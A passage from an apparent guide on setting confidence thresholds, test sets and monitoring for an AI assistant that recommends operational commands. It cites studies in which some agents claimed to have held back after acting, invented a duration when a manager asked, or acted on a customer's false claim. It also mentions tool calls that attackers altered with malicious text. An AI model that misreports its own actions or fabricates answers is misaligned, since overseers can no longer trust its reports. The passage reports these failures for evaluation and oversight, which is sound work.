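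The shortage of cases is worst for rare, dangerous actions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined tool calls that attackers had tried to alter with malicious text, and found that using one threshold for a whole call can hide failures in its most important part. The targets of the calls, such as payment accounts and email recipients, made up only about 12% of the fields. An average error rate of 1% across all fields could therefore mean a rate of about 8% in the targets, if every error fell there. In one test, only 2.9% of all fields were both altered and allowed, but every attacked target was allowed through.

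Their remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. In the disk case, the action's target and its age limit would each have their own. But each kind of field then needs its own labelled cases. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 target fields for each of six models, enough to support limits of 0.2% to 0.7%. They had only 0 to 22 credential fields, such as passwords, and the lowest limits these could support averaged 7% to 64%, depending on the model. They pool such rare fields with other high-risk ones, which gives a limit for the pool but not for credentials alone. For a company with three recorded deletions, requiring approval for every deletion is simpler and safer.

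### When documents or users change

A calibrated threshold applies to new cases only if they resemble the ones used to calibrate it. Suppose the company revises its runbook so that engineers may compress logs only after 14 days. If the search still returns the old version, advice to compress ten-day-old logs will still score high, but it will be wrong. The calibration set contains no bad recommendations of this kind, so the 5% limit doesn't apply to them. The same problem can arise if the assistant was calibrated on questions from database engineers and the company then opens it to the sales team. The questions will be vaguer, and the assistant may make different mistakes.

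Even if nothing changes, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies calibrated escalation to groups of models that debate an answer, states that its method doesn't guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups. An overall rate of 5% could mean 1.25% for the common alerts that produce four fifths of the bad proposals and 20% for the rest. An operator can calibrate each group separately, but that leaves even fewer cases for each calibration.

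When only the mix of cases has changed, the operator can reweight the old cases. Feng and colleagues do this for phone apps, giving each calibration case a weight equal to its app's share of current use divided by its share of the calibration data. If database alerts grow from 10% of an assistant's work to 40%, each old database case gets a weight of 4 and every other case gets a weight of 2/3. Feng and colleagues also cap the weights so that a few cases can't determine the threshold. Reweighting can't help with a kind of alert that never appeared in the old data, or with a rule that has changed.

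Samani and Atkeson stress that a reliability estimate holds only for the model and the kinds of input that produced it, and recommend making a new one after each known change. A model update counts as a change even if every document stays the same. For unannounced changes, they suggest giving older outcomes less weight. They also warn that a system collects data only on the actions it takes or checks. If nobody looks at the recommendations that the threshold blocks, the company won't notice when they improve, so engineers should review a random sample of them.

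A revised runbook is easier to handle than new users because the company can reuse its old questions. It can run them through the assistant again with the new text, relabel the results and recalculate the threshold. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step cases, though runbook cases may take longer. For new users, the company has no record of questions yet. Until it has collected enough labelled cases from them, the assistant can show them its advice or ask for an engineer's approval, but it shouldn't run commands for them.

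## Testing whether the checks and thresholds work

The operator should test a threshold, like corrected confidence scores, on labelled cases that were not used to set it. These cases should run through the whole system, from search to threshold, because testing the verifier alone would miss failures such as a search that never finds the runbook.

### Building the test set

The set should contain at least five kinds of case. The table gives one of each for the full disk.

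| Kind of case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The documents answer it | The disk is 92% full and nobody has compressed any logs | Compress application logs older than 7 days |
| The documents don't answer it | The disk is on a type of server that no runbook covers | Say that there is no procedure and pass the alert on |
| Near miss with one wrong setting | An engineer asks whether to compress application logs older than 5 days | Point out that the limit is 7 days |
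| Outdated or conflicting documents | The search also returns an old runbook that allows deleting transaction logs | Follow the runbook in force |
| Request for a forbidden action | An engineer asks for the command to delete transaction logs | Refuse and show the rule |

Test cases are more informative in pairs that differ in a single detail. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs, in which one change to the request, the data or the tools determines whether the agent should act or abstain. In the disk example, the second version could be the same alert with only the current runbook missing. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random would pass at most 25% of pairs on average. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to grounding checks by pairing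 the same evidence once with a correct answer and once with a hallucinated one.

A test set containing only forbidden requests could give misleading results. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models recognise explicit conflicts between instructions far better than they recognise missing information. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, as contradictory instructions caused more failures than missing or ambiguous information. The two studies used different tasks, so an operator can't assume that success on one kind of case carries over to another.

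Near misses are easy to write by hand, but Chen and colleagues found that verifiers can catch almost all deliberate errors and still do much worse on natural ones. The test set should therefore also include bad recommendations that the assistant produced on its own.

Another problem is that models may have seen public documents in training. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models and Human Experts in Managing Dyslipidemia*, AI models' answers complied with a European cholesterol guideline 91% of the time, compared with 72% for professors of medicine. But the models may have been trained on the guideline, while the professors had to answer from memory. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* recommends testing against a fixed set of reference documents instead of letting the model search the internet. The substitution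 test that Abbas and colleagues used would also expose answers that a model recalled from training.

### Labelling the cases

Two engineers who know the runbooks should label each recommendation separately, without seeing its confidence score. They judge whether the current documents support every part of it and whether it is the right step given the server's state. If their labels differ, they discuss the case, and a third engineer decides if they still can't agree. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues used this procedure in a trial of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics, where pairs of physicians judged whether a patient's treatment had failed (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

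Some disagreements arise because the document is ambiguous. If one engineer reads "stays above 90%" as ten minutes and the other as a day, the company should clarify the runbook. Until it does, the assistant should ask what is meant.

Labellers also need practice. In an earlier study of the Kenyan assistant, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians attended a half-day workshop and then scored 30 records for which four other physicians had already agreed on reference answers. Even so, one evaluator accounted for 10 of the 37 responses rated as major safety concerns. An operator should compare how often each labeller calls a recommendation bad and look into any large difference.

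Language models can label cases more cheaply. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes a set of 3,000 agent decisions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled three times each. The researchers kept only decisions with three matching labels, and GPT-5.6-Sol then reviewed those. This filtering removes many careless labels, but also the doubtful cases, where an assistant may be most likely to go wrong. The labelling model can also make the same mistake all three times.

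A simulator can show whether an action works without the need for a judge. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses simulated environments, whose exact state is known, to determine the right action for many of its cases. A company could run each recommended action on a copy of the database server, then check the free space and whether the database still recovers from a crash. Someone would still have to compare the action with the runbook.

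### Measuring errors and coverage together

Suppose the assistant drafts a recommendation for each of the 1,000 cases in a test set. Engineers label 700 of the drafts as supported and 300 as unsupported. The table shows the results at several thresholds. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Issued | Unsupported actions issued | Good actions blocked | Coverage | Error rate among issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
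| None | 1,000 | 300 | 0 of 700 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 800 | 140 | 40 of 700 (6%) | 80% | 17.5% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 40 | 140 of 700 (20%) | 60% | 6.7% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 406 of 700 (58%) | 30% | 2.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 700 of 700 (100%) | 0% | undefined |

Coverage is the number of recommendations issued divided by 1,000. The error rate is the number of unsupported actions issued divided by the number of recommendations issued. At a threshold of 0.80, for example, it is $40/600 = 6.7\%$.

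Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the number of unsupported actions from 40 to 6, which a supplier could truthfully advertise as an 85% reduction. It also cuts the number of good recommendations that reach engineers from 560 to 294. The threshold in the last row eliminates unsupported actions, but it lets through too few good recommendations for the assistant to be useful.

Testers should therefore compare two assistants at the same coverage. A rival with a 4% error rate at 60% coverage is better than this assistant, which has a 6.7% error rate there, even though this one can reach 2% by answering half as often. Models often differ in coverage. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models that recommend software packages and found refusal rates from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. If a tester divided each model's invented packages by all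 requests, every refusal would count as a request handled without error, which would favor the model that refused most.

The count of blocked drafts can also understate how often users miss a suitable procedure. Suppose the runbooks contain one in 750 of the 1,000 cases, but the assistant drafted it in only 700. At a threshold of 0.80, engineers get the procedure in 560 cases. They miss it in the other 190, because the threshold blocked 140 good drafts and the assistant never drafted the procedure in 50 cases.

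The overall figures should be broken down by kind of case. If 30 of the 40 unsupported actions at 0.80 came from outdated runbooks, removing those runbooks would help more than raising the threshold. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases, and a test set usually contains a higher proportion of traps than a normal week of alerts.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent cases would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So 300 clean cases rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not rates below that. In general, the upper limit after $n$ cases without a failure is

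$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the error rate among issued actions, $n$ is the number of issued actions. If the assistant abstained in 210 of the 300 cases and made no mistakes in the other 90, $n$ is 90 and the upper limit is about 3.3%. The 2% in the table, from 6 errors in 300 recommendations, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. If someone makes 300 near misses by editing 30 runbook entries ten times each, the assistant may fail on all ten versions of an entry or on none. In their earlier study, Agweyu and colleagues allowed for similar clustering by doubling the required sample to 1,500 records to measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point.

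The same assistant can also pass a case once and fail it the next time. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) ran agents four times on each simulated banking task. The best agent completed an average of 25.5% of tasks in a single attempt, but no agent completed more than 13.4% in all four. Repeated runs measure this inconsistency, but testing still requires new cases.

### Freezing an agent at a decision point

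Agents are harder to test than assistants that answer once, because each run can take a different course and two models may never face the same decision. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, solved this by freezing the agent just before a decision:

1. They ran agents in six existing test environments, including a simulated software company and copies of websites, on tasks likely to go wrong.
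2. They read the records and chose steps where the trouble was visible and the agent had enough evidence to respond properly.
3. They saved everything the agent had at that step: its instructions, its earlier actions, and the current screen in text form.
4. They used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to write more versions, for example by changing a colleague's question.
5. They gave the saved text to each model and asked for its reasoning and next action only.
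6. They had o4-mini score the response as faithful (2), incomplete (1) or hallucinated (0).

An action counts as hallucinated if it conflicts with the instructions, the earlier steps or what the agent can currently see. In one case, an agent had to send two employees messages about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, but the switch failed and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike. In another case, an agent asked a manager to approve taking some code repositories offline. The manager asked how long this would last, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks", a figure it had made up.

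The results table covers 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. Two DeepSeek models couldn't process some of the longer cases, so the ranges below are for the other 11.

| What had gone wrong | Lowest rate of hallucinated actions | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague asked something the agent couldn't know | 32.3% (GPT-4o) | 49.6% (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3 70B) |
| The screen didn't change as expected | 20.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 56.4% (two Llama models) |
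| The goal was impossible | 41.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 65.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| The instructions were incomplete or misleading | 20.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 49.3% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| The agent had been repeating itself | 22.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 59.1% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| An earlier action had caused an error | 18.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 40.4% (GPT-4o mini) |
| A pop-up appeared | 0% (several models) | 15.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
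| Overall | 29.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 44.2% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Agents failed most often on impossible goals, which most closely resemble an alert that no runbook covers. A typical error was clicking a button that didn't exist. These rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues chose decision points that were difficult.

The automated judge is good enough to show that the problem was common, but not to rank models with similar scores. On 160 responses that people had also scored, o4-mini agreed with the human score 75.6% of the time overall and 78.9% on hallucinated actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on hallucinated actions, at 89.5%. When o4-mini judged the same responses again with some randomness, it matched its earlier scores 82–85% of the time. Rearranging its instructions changed 12.5% of its scores in one version and 22.5% in another.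 GPT-4o's overall rate was 33.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 30.8%, a difference that judging errors could easily explain.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three models repeatedly to check that the differences were stable. They report an overall rate of 41.5% for GPT-4o in these runs, but the rates they list for the seven situations average only about 29%, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

A company can freeze its own assistant at a single decision in the same way. It could save the input from an alert where the disk is still 93% full and the log shows that a colleague has already compressed the old application logs, then ask the assistant for the next action. The answer should be to call the storage team, which an engineer can check without an automated judge. But a frozen case covers only one decision, so it can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake at the next step and recover.

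### Newer agents that should have stopped

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, from the older GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on whole tasks in simulated environments. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent's final reply amounted to a refusal or a request for clarification. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94–98% of them well designed.

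The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have abstained. Being good at acting didn't make a model better at abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.7% on acting and 43.6% on abstaining, so it would have ranked among the best on a test made up only of solvable tasks.

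The hardest pairs involved conflicting evidence, such as a file labelled 2024 when the official register listed 2025 as the approved version. Models passed only 28% of these on average, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed. This is a concern for a company that keeps old runbooks in its knowledge base. The models also weren't significantly more cautious when the task involved changing something than when it only involved writing a report.

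In the cases that called for abstention, the agents' behaviour fell into four groups:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

Tests of agents need to check both the action log and the reply. A tester who looked only at the actions would count the second group as safe, though the user might wait for work that nobody was doing, and a tester who read only the replies would count the fourth group as safe. In one case, three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, and the attempts failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

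In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged partway through a task, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output, so better search wouldn't have prevented them. All 17 models predate the second half of 2026. Current models may score higher, but a company can't infer that from their general ability.

### Field evidence from clinics

The earlier Kenyan study shows that advice can match the guidelines and still be unsafe. Clinicians at 16 clinics could click a button to get GPT-4o's advice on their current case. The model had not been given the local guidelines. Clinicians used it in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024, and physicians later reviewed 1,469 of them.

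The reviewers judged that 99% of the responses fully or mostly matched local guidelines, and found hallucinations in 3.4%. In one, the model expanded "FGC" in a clinician's notes to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%. Only 14 responses failed to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones did match them. Most of the 115 raised minor concerns, and a later audit found that many of the major concerns were matters of judgement. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed as a result.

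A much smaller review supports the same conclusion. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians examined about 20 cases. They judged 95% of the model's recommendations to be consistent with the guidelines, but agreed with only 65% of the recommendations. An operator who measures only agreement with the documents would miss this difference.

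The later trial tested whether the assistant's advice improved patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a new version of the assistant, which commented automatically on their notes and marked possible problems green, yellow or red. It also had instructions meant to keep its advice in line with national guidelines. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

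Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The assistant improved the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded in clinicians' notes. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated 4.2% of them as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

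No serious harm was traced to the assistant, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Most companies won't have that many cases, so they will usually have to rely on intermediate measures, such as the number of unsupported actions the assistant recommends.

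### Customer support in simulation

The customer support evidence is further from real use, because Shi and colleagues used simulated customers of an invented bank. Their agents had to search 698 documents, find out which tools they could use, and change the customer's records. The 97 tasks needed an average of about 19 documents each. A program marked a task as complete only if the bank's database ended up in the right state, so wrong actions and missing required steps both counted as failures.

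GPT-5.2 had the best result with ordinary search, at 25.5%. When the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. In one task, the customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank's policy was to automatically reject an increase while a dispute was open, but many agents made the requests in the order the customer gave them. In another, a customer falsely said all the disputes had been approved, and many agents paid out the credits without checking.

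These scores are already out of date. Qwen3.8 Max now has the top score on the banking tasks, 51.3%, on a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. That is about twice the original result, but the model still fails nearly half the tasks.

### Whether people catch bad advice

Many companies rely on the person reading the advice as the final check. That check was weak in the earlier Kenyan study, where clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) but only about 22% of the beneficial ones.

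These figures may overstate how much the assistant misled clinicians. The study had no comparison group, and some of the harmful responses endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left such a mistake alone would appear to have adopted the advice, while following beneficial advice usually required a change. Endorsing a mistake is still a serious weakness in a check, because it removes a chance to correct the mistake.

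Warnings didn't solve the problem in the later trial. Clinicians fully followed the advice in red alerts in 19.5% of the reviewed cases and partly followed it in 57.3%. The expert panel rated most of the advice as safe, but considered clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Citations can increase people's trust in an answer without making them check it more carefully. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites experiments in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust fell when people checked the references and found them wrong. So a citation helps only if someone checks it, and an assistant could make that easier by showing the runbook's exact words beside the command.

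Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered them. About half said that hallucinations hadn't changed their trust. Self-reports can't show how many errors people failed to notice.

A review summarised by Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which studies often confuse. An engineer might doubt a command and still run it because the alert is urgent. Asking engineers how much they trust the assistant therefore doesn't measure how well they catch its mistakes.

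A company can measure this on a test server by mixing known bad recommendations with good ones and randomly varying whether engineers see a citation, the quoted passage, a confidence score or none of these. It should then count how many bad recommendations engineers carry out, how many good ones they reject, and how long they take. To detect an improvement from catching 50% of bad recommendations to catching 70%, it would need about 93 bad recommendations in each group. Confidence scores need particular care because a high score on a bad recommendation could discourage engineers from checking it.

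The result also affects the thresholds. In the earlier example, the average time lost to a wrong command was 43 minutes when an engineer had to approve it, compared with 190 when the assistant ran it alone. If engineers approved 58% of wrong commands, the first figure would rise to about 110 minutes, and the company would have to recalculate when to ask for approval.

### Monitoring after release

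An assistant's performance can change after release because suppliers update their models, even if the company changes nothing. Agweyu and colleagues argue in the earlier study that health systems should monitor AI tools continuously, much as they watch for side effects of new drugs. Their later trial had an independent safety board that reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. A company could likewise release an assistant to one team first and decide in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant.

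Teams can track several measures daily without labelling: coverage, the spread of confidence scores, the share of searches that find no suitable passage, and how often engineers reject or edit the advice. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but stable figures don't prove that the advice is still good. For instance, when a runbook goes out of date, advice based on it can become wrong while confidence scores and coverage stay the same.

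Engineers therefore need to label a random sample of recommendations, including some that the threshold blocked. Suppose the company accepts a 2% error rate among issued recommendations and reviews 200 of them each month. At that rate, it should expect about four errors a month, and nine or more in only about one month in fifty, so nine is a reasonable alarm level. But if the true rate doubled to 4%, a month's sample would set off the alarm only about 40% of the time. Monthly sampling is too slow to be the only safeguard, and a single forbidden action should trigger an investigation immediately.

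The company should also rerun its fixed test set whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the search, the verifier or the documents, and at regular intervals in case a supplier has made an unannounced change. If a procedure has changed, the company should update the labels before rerunning the tests. It should also add new cases from real incidents. Cases the developers have used repeatedly to fix problems no longer give a fair test, so the company needs to keep some cases the developers haven't seen.

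If most of the new errors come from one outdated runbook, the company should remove that runbook rather than raise the threshold. A higher threshold would block good advice on other topics and might still let the runbook's instructions through. Recalibration makes sense when the scores no longer match outcomes across many kinds of cases, or when the assistant has started to receive a different mix of requests.
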